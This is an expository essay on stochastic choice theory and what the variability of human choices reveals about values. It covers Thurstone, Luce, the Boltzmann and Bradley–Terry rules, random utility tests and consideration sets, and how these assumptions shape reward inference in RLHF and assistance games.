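# What the Randomness of Human Choices Reveals About Values, and When It Misleads AI Assistants

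## Varying choices and the formula used to read them

Stochastic choice is choice that varies when the same person, or the same population, faces the same options again. Psychologists have measured it for about a century, economists use it to forecast demand, and engineers who train AI systems encounter it whenever they try to infer what people want from what they choose. Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, notes that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether days or minutes separate the trials.

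Suppose a person chooses between the same two options 100 times, picking A 75 times and B 25 times. An AI assistant has this record and will soon have to choose for the person. To predict the person's next pick, the assistant should guess A and expect to be right about three times in four. But if A now costs ten dollars more than B, or takes an hour longer, the assistant needs to know how much more the person values A. The counts alone don't give that amount, so the assistant also needs a theory that connects them to value.

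Such theories share a few terms. The menu is the set of options available in one choice, here A and B. The choice probability of A is the share of picks that A would get if the repetitions went on forever. The observed 75 percent estimates this probability, and with 100 independent repetitions the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about two-thirds to five-sixths. Utility is a number for how much a person values an option, which machine-learning researchers usually call reward. Strength of preference is the size of the utility difference between two options, while the sign of that difference shows which option the person prefers. Two people can both prefer A, one slightly and the other intensely.

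Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, start from a loose link between preference and choice, in which people are more likely to choose what they more strongly prefer. The assistant may then conclude that the person prefers A to B, and that this preference is stronger than the preference in another pair where choices split 60 to 40. Calculating how much stronger requires a particular curve from utility differences to probabilities, and Cavagnaro and Regenwetter say that the most popular curves, the logit and the probit, rest on "convenience assumptions". Choice probabilities also need not depend on the utility difference alone. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that divides this difference by a distance between the options, which represents how hard they are to compare, so the same difference can produce a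 75–25 split for one pair and a 95–5 split for another.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

The idea that inconsistency measures something goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone's typical subject compares two specimens of handwriting, many times over, and does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes on the observer fluctuates around a most common value, and that on each occasion the observer names whichever specimen happens to make the better impression at that moment. Two specimens that lie far apart on the scale of excellence will rarely trade places. Two that lie close together will do so often, and the proportion of verdicts therefore carries information about the distance:

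S(A) − S(B) = x × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2cσ(A)σ(B))

S is the position of each item on the scale, and σ is the spread of the impressions it makes, which is large for an ambiguous item. The correlation between the two items' fluctuations is c; an observer in a generous mood may rate both specimens higher than usual. The value of x comes from a table of the normal distribution and converts the observed proportion into standard deviations, so 75 percent becomes 0.67. If both items have the same spread σ and the fluctuations are independent, the distance between A and B is 0.95σ. If the spread were twice as large, the same 75 picks would imply twice the distance.

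In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, Thurstone pointed out that his law needs no physical measurement of the items. It therefore applies to values that have no objective counterpart, but for the same reason nobody can sort the judgments into correct and incorrect ones. The proportions are "merely proportions of similar judgments". Likewise, nothing in an assistant's record of 75 and 25 marks the 25 picks of B as errors.

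The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a simpler formula in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. In the running example, A has three times the weight of B.

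Economists adopted the formula through Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine in 2002 that he had started from a population in which tastes differ. Each traveller takes whichever of car or bus suits them better, and the analyst sees the share of travellers who choose each. His team tested the approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway, then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast gave the railway about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before it opened and forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But a model can accurately forecast how often people choose something and still misjudge why they choose it. McFadden added that his team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated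 both how far people would walk to a station and how much they would use buses.

Thurstone's variation occurs within one observer from one occasion to the next, while McFadden's can come from differences in what people want, even if each person always chooses the same way. Thurstone had already extended his law from one judge to many, but he called this safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against parts of the specimen. The same mathematics now described both kinds of variation, so a share of 75 percent does not show which kind produced it.

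### The Boltzmann rule

Research on AI mostly uses Luce's formula with the weights written as exponentials of reward. The result is the Boltzmann rule, or logit rule, and people who follow it are "Boltzmann-rational":

P(x) = exp(βr(x)) / Σ exp(βr(y))

Here r(x) is the reward of option x, the sum runs over every option y on the menu, and β is the rationality parameter, a number that sets how strongly differences in reward govern the choice. With two options the rule shrinks to

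P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first documented it in 1928, in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley and Terry advised analysts to compare items by the logarithms of their weights, because logarithms put them on a linear scale; *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes the passage. Those logarithms are the rewards in the Boltzmann rule, multiplied by β.

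The running case now takes one line of arithmetic. The odds of A against B are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Under the rule the odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). So β × gap = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Sampling error leaves a range from about 0.7 to 1.6. Other counts translate in the same way:

| Picks of A in 100 | Odds | β × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
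| 90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 100 | – | no finite value |

Extra picks change the estimate more towards the end of the scale. Going from 50 picks to 60 adds 0.41, while going from 90 to 99 adds 2.40. So if a person is nearly always consistent, a few stray picks change the estimate a lot.

The calculation gives only the product β × gap, but the assistant needs the gap itself. If β is 1, the gap is 1.10. If β is 2, the gap is 0.55, and if β is one half, it is 2.20. The usual solution is to fix β in advance, often at a single value for every person and every pair of options. The assistant then treats every remaining difference in consistency as a difference in value. Suppose the same person picks C over D 95 times in 100. The odds are 19 to 1, so β × gap is 2.94, and with a common β the assistant concludes that the choice between C and D matters 2.7 times as much to this person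 as the choice between A and B. This conclusion follows only if the person is equally noisy about both pairs.

As β approaches 0, every option becomes equally likely whatever its reward, and choices carry no information about value. When β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option, even if it is only slightly better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that in this limit each choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must have a reward at least as high as every alternative. In the running case, the 75 picks of A require r(A) ≥ r(B) and the 25 picks of B require r(B) ≥ r(A), so A and B must be worth exactly the same. An assistant that assumed perfect choice would therefore have to ignore that the person picked A three times as often as B, which is the most informative thing in the record. That is a good practical reason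 to allow for some kind of noise, but it doesn't show that the noise should be Boltzmann. The Boltzmann formula can be derived in several ways, each with its own assumptions about the person.

β also controls how fast a learner becomes sure. Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that A is better by one unit or that B is. Each pick of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first by exp(β), and each pick of B divides them by the same amount. After 75 of one and 25 of the other the net factor is exp(50β). With β = 0.1 that is about 148, which is strong evidence. With β = 1 it is roughly 5 followed by 21 zeros. A quarter of the picks went the other way, and the learner is certain all the same. The calculation treats the 100 picks as independent pieces of evidence once the reward is given. A person who picked B 25 times in a row because of one misunderstanding would break that condition.

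### Where AI systems rely on the rule

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a reward function from a person's actions. Given the possible states, the possible actions, where each action leads, and a record of what the person did, the learner looks for rewards that would explain the record. Cundy and Filan (2018) note in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the earliest versions implicitly assumed the person acted optimally. Researchers now commonly assume that the person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect from that action onwards.

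Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use the Bradley–Terry rule to fit these marks with a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry rule.

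The standard RLHF formula, as given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), has no β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. The score gap then has to account for all of the annotators' inconsistency. Some researchers restore β and give each annotator a separate value as a measure of reliability or expertise.

The size of the gap matters in the next step of training. Suppose response A scores 1.10 higher than response B. In Liu and colleagues' ideal solution, training multiplies the odds that the model produces A rather than B by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 1, the odds triple. With τ = 0.1, they grow by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and the model almost never produces B, although annotators picked it a quarter of the time.

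An assistance game is a model in which an AI system shares a person's goal but has to learn what it is from the person's behaviour. Its designers must specify how the goal produces that behaviour, and they often use the Boltzmann rule. In the off-switch game, a small example that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot is about to act and the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. If the person switches it off in 75 of 100 similar situations, the Boltzmann rule again gives a β × gap of 1.10 in favour of stopping.

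Jeon and colleagues brought these uses under one heading, reward-rational choice. Their proposal is that almost anything a person does around a robot counts as a choice from some set of options, and that the person makes this choice approximately as the Boltzmann rule describes. The designer has to supply two things. One is the set of options, which may be explicit, as when two videos stand side by side on a screen, or implicit. The other is a "grounding function", which translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function scores only behaviour. Some of their cases:

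| What the person does | Options | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off, or does not | Off; no action | Standing still from that moment on; carrying on as planned |
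| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction that fits the setting | Any trajectory consistent with the words, all equally likely |

The off switch is the clearest example of this gain. A press of the button is only one bit by itself. Once the designer specifies that the person could have done nothing instead, the robot can treat the press as a choice between two courses of events and infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Because the same rule gives every type of feedback a probability, a learner can combine a demonstration, three corrections and a shutdown into one estimate by multiplying their probabilities.

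The drawback is that all of them depend on the same assumptions about the person. Jeon and colleagues write that an implicit set of options is risky because the designer never observes it and may get it wrong. They add that with a wrong model of the person, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Other ways to arrive at 75 in 100

The figure of 1.10 depends on how the picks came about, and quite different histories would leave the same record:

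- The person may have overlooked A on 25 occasions and taken it every time they noticed it, in which case the menu the assistant has on file is larger than the one the person chose from.
- A and B may be worth almost the same to the person, so that passing trifles settle each pick and the lean towards A means little.
- Perhaps the person wants variety and mixes on purpose, because A three times in four suits them better than either option every time.
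- One option may be far better for the person, who finds the two hard to compare and often cannot tell which it is.
- The person may want B and keep picking A out of a false belief about what A contains, so that the majority of the picks are the mistaken ones.
- Or the record may pool 100 people who chose once each, 75 of whom would always take A and 25 of whom would always take B.

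## What choice frequencies can and cannot reveal about values

All six of these histories are compatible with one general model, at least while A and B are the only options. In a random utility model the person picks the best option on every occasion, but the utilities themselves vary from one occasion to the next. Write M for the menu and U for the utility function that happens to hold at the moment of choice. Then

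P(x from M) = probability that U(x) > U(y) for every other option y in M

The model requires that ties have probability zero and that the distribution of U be the same for every menu. Without the second requirement, it would fit any set of choice frequencies.

Only the order of the utilities affects a choice, so a distribution over rankings can replace a distribution over utility functions. The lecture slides *“Stochastic Choice Theory” by Tomasz Strzalecki* (Im, 2024) state this equivalence for any finite set of options. With a single pair, the model trivially reproduces the assistant's record if the ranking AB has a probability of 75 percent and BA has 25 percent. To test the model, the assistant needs choices from more menus.

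### Testing for random utility

If option A is the best of A, B and C on some occasion, it is also the best of any two that include it. In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu therefore never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, a property called regularity. If A's share of choices rose from 30 percent to 50 percent after C was added to a menu of A and B, no random utility model could account for it. Experimenters have found such increases with certain kinds of added option.

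Choices from pairs alone can test whether a person's choices could come from a ranking that varies at random. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. A person who chose A over B, B over C and C over A 75 percent of the time each would reach 2.25 and fail the test.

Here is a made-up record that passes:

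| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 75% | 25% | – |
| A, C | 70% | – | 30% |
| B, C | – | 35% | 65% |
| A, B, C | 60% | 15% | 25% |

When C joins A and B, A's share falls by 15 points. Those are the occasions on which C ranks first and A ranks above B, so the ranking CAB must have a probability of 15 percent. The same subtraction gives the other five:

| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
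|---|---|---|
| CAB | 0.75 − 0.60 | 0.15 |
| CBA | 0.25 − 0.15 | 0.10 |
| BAC | 0.70 − 0.60 | 0.10 |
| BCA | 0.30 − 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ABC | 0.35 − 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ACB | 0.65 − 0.25 | 0.40 |

The six probabilities add up to 1 and none is negative. Each is a Block–Marschak term, and the Block–Marschak inequalities require all such terms to be at least zero. Each option also has a term for when it is the only one available. For A, this term is 1 − 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.60 = 0.15, the probability that A comes last, which equals the combined probability of the rankings BCA and CBA. With three options, regularity guarantees that all the inequalities hold, and the data determine the probability of every ranking.

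With four options, choice frequencies can satisfy regularity without fitting any random utility model. Suppose A gets 75 percent of choices from {A, B}, 50 percent from {A, B, C}, and 50 percent from {A, B, D}. In a random utility model, C displaces A on 25 percent of occasions and so does D, so together they displace it on at most 50 percent. A must therefore keep at least 25 percent of choices from {A, B, C, D}. A share of 10 percent would satisfy regularity but fall below this minimum.

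H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found the general form of these conditions around 1960. For an option x and a menu M that contains it,

q(x, M) = Σ (−1)^(number of options in N but not in M) × P(x from N)

where the sum runs over every menu N that contains all of M. This is the probability that every option outside M beats x, while x beats everything else in M. Block and Marschak proved that in a random utility model no q is negative. The converse came from Jean-Claude Falmagne in 1978, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts: if no q is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities. So the inequalities characterize the model completely.

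A pooled record can pass the test even if some of the people in it don't fit the model. Pooling people's choices averages their terms, as Caliari and Petri's *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) explains. Suppose one term is −0.2 for a tenth of the population, who violate regularity, and +0.1 for everyone else. The pooled term is +0.07, so the pooled record doesn't show the violation.

### The same share can mean different amounts

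Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another. In the example, A beats B on 75 percent of occasions, but the six probabilities don't show whether it wins by a little or a lot. To measure the size of the difference, analysts split utility into a fixed part and noise, U(x) = r(x) + noise(x). Every random utility model on a finite set of options can be written this way, so the split alone restricts nothing, and the measured size comes from the analyst's assumptions about the noise.

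Logistic noise in the gap gives the Boltzmann rule, and 75 percent becomes β × gap = 1.10. Under normal noise, Thurstone's choice, it becomes 0.67 standard deviations. Part of the difference is only a matter of units: with β = 1 the logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so 1.10 is 0.61 of its standard deviations. But the relative sizes of gaps also depend on the curve:

| Share of A | Logistic: β × gap | Normal: gap in standard deviations | Logistic gap ÷ its gap at 75% | Normal gap ÷ its gap at 75% |
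|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

When one option is chosen up to about 90 percent of the time, it hardly matters which noise curve an assistant assumes. At 99.9 percent, an assistant that assumes logistic noise will infer a value gap 6.3 times the one at 75 percent, while one that assumes normal noise will infer a gap 4.6 times as large. Choices between a single pair of options can't show which curve is right, because either curve can fit any share by adjusting the gap. Several pairs can help, since the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Under this constraint, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 61.8 percent of the time in the three-option record, and the normal curve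 predicts 61.4 percent. It would take tens of thousands of choices to tell these predictions apart. Both are also well below the 70 percent in the record, so neither curve fits it, even though random utility fits it exactly.

In machine learning, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes the comparison probabilities, which the data can reveal, from the Bradley–Terry scores, which exist only if the probabilities have the right structure. Even then, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong curve between rewards and choice probabilities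 can bias the inferred rewards and misalign a system trained on them. His method leaves the curve unrestricted and learns the system's behaviour directly, without first inferring the reward. It still assumes that a single number for each comparison captures everything that matters to the choice.

A more serious problem arises if the noise differs by question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale q, which replaces 1/β in the Boltzmann rule. An unclear prompt might have a large q, and comparisons reveal only the gap divided by q.

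This undermines the earlier conclusion that a 95–5 pair matters 2.7 times as much as a 75–25 pair. If choices on the 75–25 question are three times as noisy, its gap is 3 × 1.10 = 3.30, against 2.94 for the 95–5 question, so the person cares slightly more about the question they answered less consistently. An assistant that used choice frequencies alone to decide which question deserves more effort would then choose the wrong one.

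Outside information about amounts can sometimes fix the scale. Khorasani and colleagues consider a model in which each comparison comes with a known margin, a number in reward units that the model subtracts from the gap before dividing by q. They prove that the margins determine q only if it is impossible to reproduce them by giving each response a number and taking differences. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C don't determine q, because the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them. If the last margin is 3, no such numbers exist and q has only one possible value. The theorem treats the model's comparison scores as given, but annotators supply only choices and rough strength labels. Most prompts in the training data also have just one pair of responses, which can't identify q. The researchers therefore estimate q from features shared across prompts, and they caution that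 their estimate may reflect their models' errors as well as annotators' uncertainty.

Assumptions about noise have changed conclusions in economics. Buschena and Zilberman (2000) studied choices between lotteries to test whether people follow expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Rival theories did better than expected utility when the analysis assumed that every question was equally noisy, but no better when it allowed the noise to vary by question.

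### When the more frequent choice is worth less

An assistant might give up on amounts and trust only the direction: 75 picks of A in 100 should at least show that A is better. That doesn't follow either. Let A be cycling to work and B the train. On dry days, which are 75 percent of days, the person values cycling 1 unit more than the train. On wet days they value it 4 units less. They cycle three days in four, yet the mean advantage of cycling is

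0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25

The assistant should pick the train if it has to commit to one of the two for a whole month, but if it can look out of the window each morning, it should do what the person does.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) defines a preference for A over B as a higher mean utility for A. Under this definition, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options, however lopsided the frequencies are, unless we make an assumption about the shape of the noise. The paper describes this general result as well known to specialists but rarely stated.

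If the momentary gap in utility between two options varies symmetrically around its mean, the option chosen more than half the time has the higher mean utility. Logistic and normal noise in the gap are both symmetric, and so is the difference between any two independent shocks from the same distribution, even a skewed one. A weaker assumption is also enough: that the median gap equals the mean gap. The cycling example violates this assumption because its median gap is +1 and its mean gap is −0.25.

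Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that symmetry can fail in an ordinary model of changing tastes. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. They value an amount of money m at m^α, where α measures their appetite for risk and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. They choose the lottery whenever α exceeds 1, which is 40 percent of the time. The lottery's utility minus the sure payment's ranges from −0.83 to +2.31, so they can favor the lottery much more strongly than they ever favor the sure payment. The mean difference is about +0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetry would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment, although the lottery has the higher mean utility.

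The example also relies on comparing utilities across states of mind, which choices alone don't justify. If all the cyclist's wet-day utilities were divided by ten, every choice would stay the same, but the mean gap would become 0.75 − 0.1 = +0.65. So for fluctuating tastes, the mean depends on a judgment about how much a strong wish on one day counts against a mild wish on another. A person with fixed values who misperceives the options does have a definite true gap, and most of their picks could be mistakes.

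The ordinary reading of frequencies still has some support. In experiments on perception, where there is a right answer, people give it more often when the difference between the stimuli is larger. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee estimated people's utilities from the bets they accepted about half the time. Among the remaining bets, people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often as the estimated difference grew. But Mosteller and Nogee had to assume that a 50–50 split means indifference, and skewed noise breaks that link between frequency and mean. Researchers can instead use response times to recover the sign of the mean difference in value without assuming symmetric noise, provided that people decide faster when the momentary gap is larger.

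### Different tastes, identical choices

With four or more options, even perfect data on every menu can leave the distribution of rankings undetermined. Im gives an example with two populations, each split equally between two types of people:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Matched population | A B C D | B A D C |
| Crossed population | A B D C | B A C D |

Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the matched population, but D to C in the crossed population. Choice frequencies can't distinguish the two populations because they are the same on every menu. Any menu that contains A and B splits 50–50 between them, a menu with only one of the two gives that option every choice, and {C, D} splits 50–50. If an assistant sees a new user pick A over B and has to guess between C and D for them, the right guess is certain to be C if the user comes from the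 matched population and D if they come from the crossed one.

With linked choices, the assistant could easily tell the two populations apart. It would need to see what the same person picks from {A, B} and from {C, D} while their tastes stay the same. Anonymous totals for each menu don't show this, however many people contribute to them. An assumption about the structure of people's preferences can also distinguish the populations. Suppose the options run from A, the safest, to D, the riskiest, and people differ only in how much risk they like. Then anyone who leans towards A over B must also lean towards C over D, which leaves only the matched population.

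Choices between lotteries can also distinguish the two populations. Suppose people choose among four lotteries, each with a 50–50 chance of two prizes: A or C, A or D, B or C, and B or D. Under expected utility, the matched population splits between "A or C" and "B or D", while the crossed population splits between "A or D" and "B or C". *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) examines when choice frequencies over lotteries determine the distribution of preferences. They do if everyone follows expected utility, and also under a model of disappointment aversion. Under weighted expected utility, they do with three prizes but not with four, so even a theory slightly more flexible than expected utility can leave the distribution undetermined.

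### Several routes to the Boltzmann rule

The Boltzmann rule avoids many of these problems by assuming that the noise has a particular symmetric shape and, with a common β, that all questions are equally noisy. Quite different accounts of the person lead to the same formula, so a good fit to the data does not show that the rule describes how the person chooses.

Luce's condition applies only to choice frequencies, and requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever other options are available. The three-option record above violates it, because A beats B by 3 to 1 in the pair and by 4 to 1 when C is present. A record that satisfies the condition doesn't show why the person's choices vary. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) similarly derives a broader family, mixtures of logit rules, from three conditions on the probabilities that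 an analyst predicts.

The second derivation starts from random utility, where each option's utility U(x) is its reward r(x) plus an independent shock from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values. If the shock has scale 1/β and w(x) = exp(βr(x)), the probability that U(x) stays below some level u is exp(−w(x) × exp(−βu)). Replace every utility U with T = exp(−βU), so that the chosen option, which has the highest utility, has the lowest T. Each T behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at a constant rate w(x). The chance that x's alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the total rate, w(x) / Σ w(y), which is the Boltzmann rule. The algebra is the same whether the shocks are real changes in what the person wants or errors in how they perceive fixed values.

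Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They suppose that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice would have that average, and they select the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out. That pattern follows the Boltzmann rule, with a lower β for a larger ε. Their conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent is too strong, because the entropy step reflects what the analyst doesn't know about the person. Someone who takes any option above a threshold will pick two acceptable options worth 5 and 9 equally often, but under the Boltzmann rule they would pick the 9 more often.

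The derivation also doesn't justify using the same β for every menu. Suppose a person loses 0.25 units on average whatever the menu. If two options are 1 unit apart, the person picks the worse one 25 percent of the time, and β is 1.10. If the options are 10 units apart, the person picks the worse one 2.5 percent of the time, and β is 0.37.

In the last account the person chooses the probabilities themselves. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who maximize expected utility minus a cost that depends on the probabilities. If the cost is negative entropy with weight 1/β, the person maximizes

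Σ p(x) r(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln p(x)

At the best mixture, shifting a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so r(x) − (1/β) ln p(x) is the same for every option. This makes p(x) proportional to exp(βr(x)), which is the logit rule. The entropy term can represent a liking for variety, or hedging by someone unsure of their own utility. It can also represent the effort of reliably choosing the better option instead of picking at random, which takes no effort. Models in which attention takes effort, and models in which people accumulate evidence before choosing, can also lead to the logit rule.

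The cause matters a great deal to an assistant that is considering whether to supply A every time. Take β = 1, r(A) = 1.10 and r(B) = 0, which gives the familiar 75–25 split in every row below. The values are averages, with shocks averaging zero and random picking costing no effort:

| Why the person varies | Value of the person's own choices | Value if the assistant always supplies A |
|---|---|---|
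| Tastes change, with Gumbel shocks | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Values are fixed, and Gumbel shocks distort perception | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| The person likes to mix | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Choosing carefully takes effort | 0.69 | 1.10 |

Taking over the choice makes the person worse off in two of these cases and better off in the other two. The choice probabilities are identical in all four, so neither a good logit fit nor more data of the same kind can identify the cause.

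Choices that depart from logit can be more informative. Logit belongs to both random utility and the class of models studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, who show that each class also allows some patterns of choice across menus that the other does not. They add that choices from given menus cannot reveal whether a person prefers to have more options or fewer. To learn how many options to show, an assistant would have to let the person choose between menus.

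## Inferring which options a person considered

Suppose the person in the running case always prefers A to B but overlooks A a quarter of the time. They pick A whenever they notice it and B otherwise, so the record again has 75 picks of A and 25 of B. The 75 percent is now the probability that they notice A, and it would be the same whether A was better by a cent or by a year's salary. The Boltzmann estimate of 1.10 for β × gap therefore doesn't measure how much better A is.

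The options a person notices or weighs are called their consideration set, a term from marketing research on brands. An assistant rarely observes this set and usually knows only which options were available.

### Separating attention from preference

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, study a person whose ranking of the options never changes and whose choices vary only because their attention does. The person notices each option x with probability γ(x), independently of the others, and picks the best option they notice. Therefore

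P(x from M) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y))

where the product runs over every option y in M that the person ranks above x. A person who notices nothing takes a default, such as leaving the shop. The formula contains a ranking and some attention probabilities, but no utilities, so choice frequencies cannot reveal strength of preference in this model at all.

A single pair does not even reveal the ranking. The person may prefer A, notice it 75 percent of the time and never miss B. Or they may prefer B, notice it only 25 percent of the time and never miss A. In the second case, an assistant that always supplies the more frequent pick gives the person the worse option every time. Smaller menus separate the two cases:

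| Menu | Prefers A, notices it 75% of the time | Prefers B, notices it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 75%, B 25% | A 75%, B 25% |
| A alone | A 75%, nothing 25% | A 100% |
| B alone | B 100% | B 25%, nothing 75% |

In the first case, removing B leaves A's share at 75 percent, because the person chooses B only when they have missed A. Removing A raises B's share from 25 percent to 100 percent. On any menu, if removing B doesn't change A's share but removing A increases B's, the person ranks A above B. Under the Boltzmann rule, by contrast, removing any option increases the share of every other option.

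Once the ranking is known, the attention probabilities follow from how often the person picks the best option on a menu. With three options, the analyst can find them without knowing the ranking, from how often the person takes the default. Let d(A, B) be the share of occasions on which someone facing A and B takes neither. Then

γ(A) = 1 − √( d(A, B) × d(A, C) / d(B, C) )

A person who notices each option independently, and walks away only when they notice none, might walk away from {A, B} 10 percent of the time, from {A, C} 12.5 percent and from {B, C} 20 percent. The chance that they miss A is then the square root of (0.10 × 0.125) / 0.20, which is 0.25, so they notice A 75 percent of the time.

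Failing to notice options can also make a consistent person look incoherent. In one of Manzini and Mariotti's examples, a person ranks A above B and B above C, but notices them with probabilities 4/9, 1/2 and 9/10. They pick A more often than B (44 percent against 28), B more often than C (50 against 45), and C more often than A (50 against 44). No Bradley–Terry scores can produce this cycle. An analyst might conclude that the person has no stable preferences, when they just notice the better options less often.

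The method fails when there is no default option, which is common because annotators who compare two AI responses usually have to pick one. Manzini and Mariotti consider a person who, in this situation, looks again until they notice something. If such a person chooses A over B 75 percent of the time, they might rank A first, and notice A half the time and B a third of the time. The same choices fit equally well with someone who ranks B first, and notices A 75 percent of the time and B 20 percent.

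How much attention an option gets may also depend on the other options available, as when a bright package distracts from a dull one. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if this dependence can take any form, every ranking fits every set of choice probabilities, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. So the inference relies on assuming that an option attracts the same attention whatever the other options are. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands in which consideration of one brand was nearly uncorrelated with consideration of another, which gives the assumption some support in shops but not much in other settings.

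Even when the model fits perfectly, a person who seems to overlook an option some of the time may instead not be in the mood for it. The same choice probabilities arise if the person sees every option, is "in the mood" for each only some of the time, and picks the best of those they are in the mood for. To distinguish the two cases, Manzini and Mariotti imagine a restaurant that brings the wrong dish, one that the diner ranks above the dish they ordered. A diner who had overlooked it on the menu will be pleased, while one who was not in the mood for it will be annoyed. An assistant that supplies A on every occasion risks annoying the person in the same way.

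### Estimating consideration from data

To check whether such methods work, researchers need people whose consideration sets they already know. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, created this situation in a laboratory. They gave each of 149 Yale students $25 and asked them to make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random subset of the same ten goods at random prices. By design, five of the goods appeared much less often than the others, and every good was more likely to appear when its price was high. At the end, each student received the good from one of their choices and kept the rest of the $25.

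They then analysed the choices three times. Each dollar figure in the last column is the difference in utility divided by the effect of one dollar on utility.

| What the analysis assumes | Effect of one dollar on utility | Value of good 1 compared with good 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Students chose from what was on the screen | −0.173 | About $2 more |
| Students chose from all ten goods | −0.054 | About $26 less |
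| Unknown subsets, estimated from the choices | −0.157 | About $4 more |

Good 1 was one of the goods that rarely appeared on the screen. An analyst who assumes that students saw all ten goods infers that they disliked good 1 by an amount worth more than its full shop price, although they actually slightly preferred it to good 10. Expensive goods appeared more often and therefore sold more often, so the analyst also underestimates the students' dislike of high prices by more than two-thirds.

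The third analysis uses a symmetry in how demand responds to prices. If people consider every option, raising the price of good 1 by a dollar changes demand for good 2 by as much as raising the price of good 2 by a dollar changes demand for good 1. When prices also affect which options people notice, this symmetry breaks, and the pattern of the differences shows how attention responds to each price. For example, attentive insurance customers are as likely to switch when their own plan becomes $100 more expensive as when every rival plan becomes $100 cheaper. Customers who compare plans only when their own becomes unsuitable will respond to the first change but miss the second.

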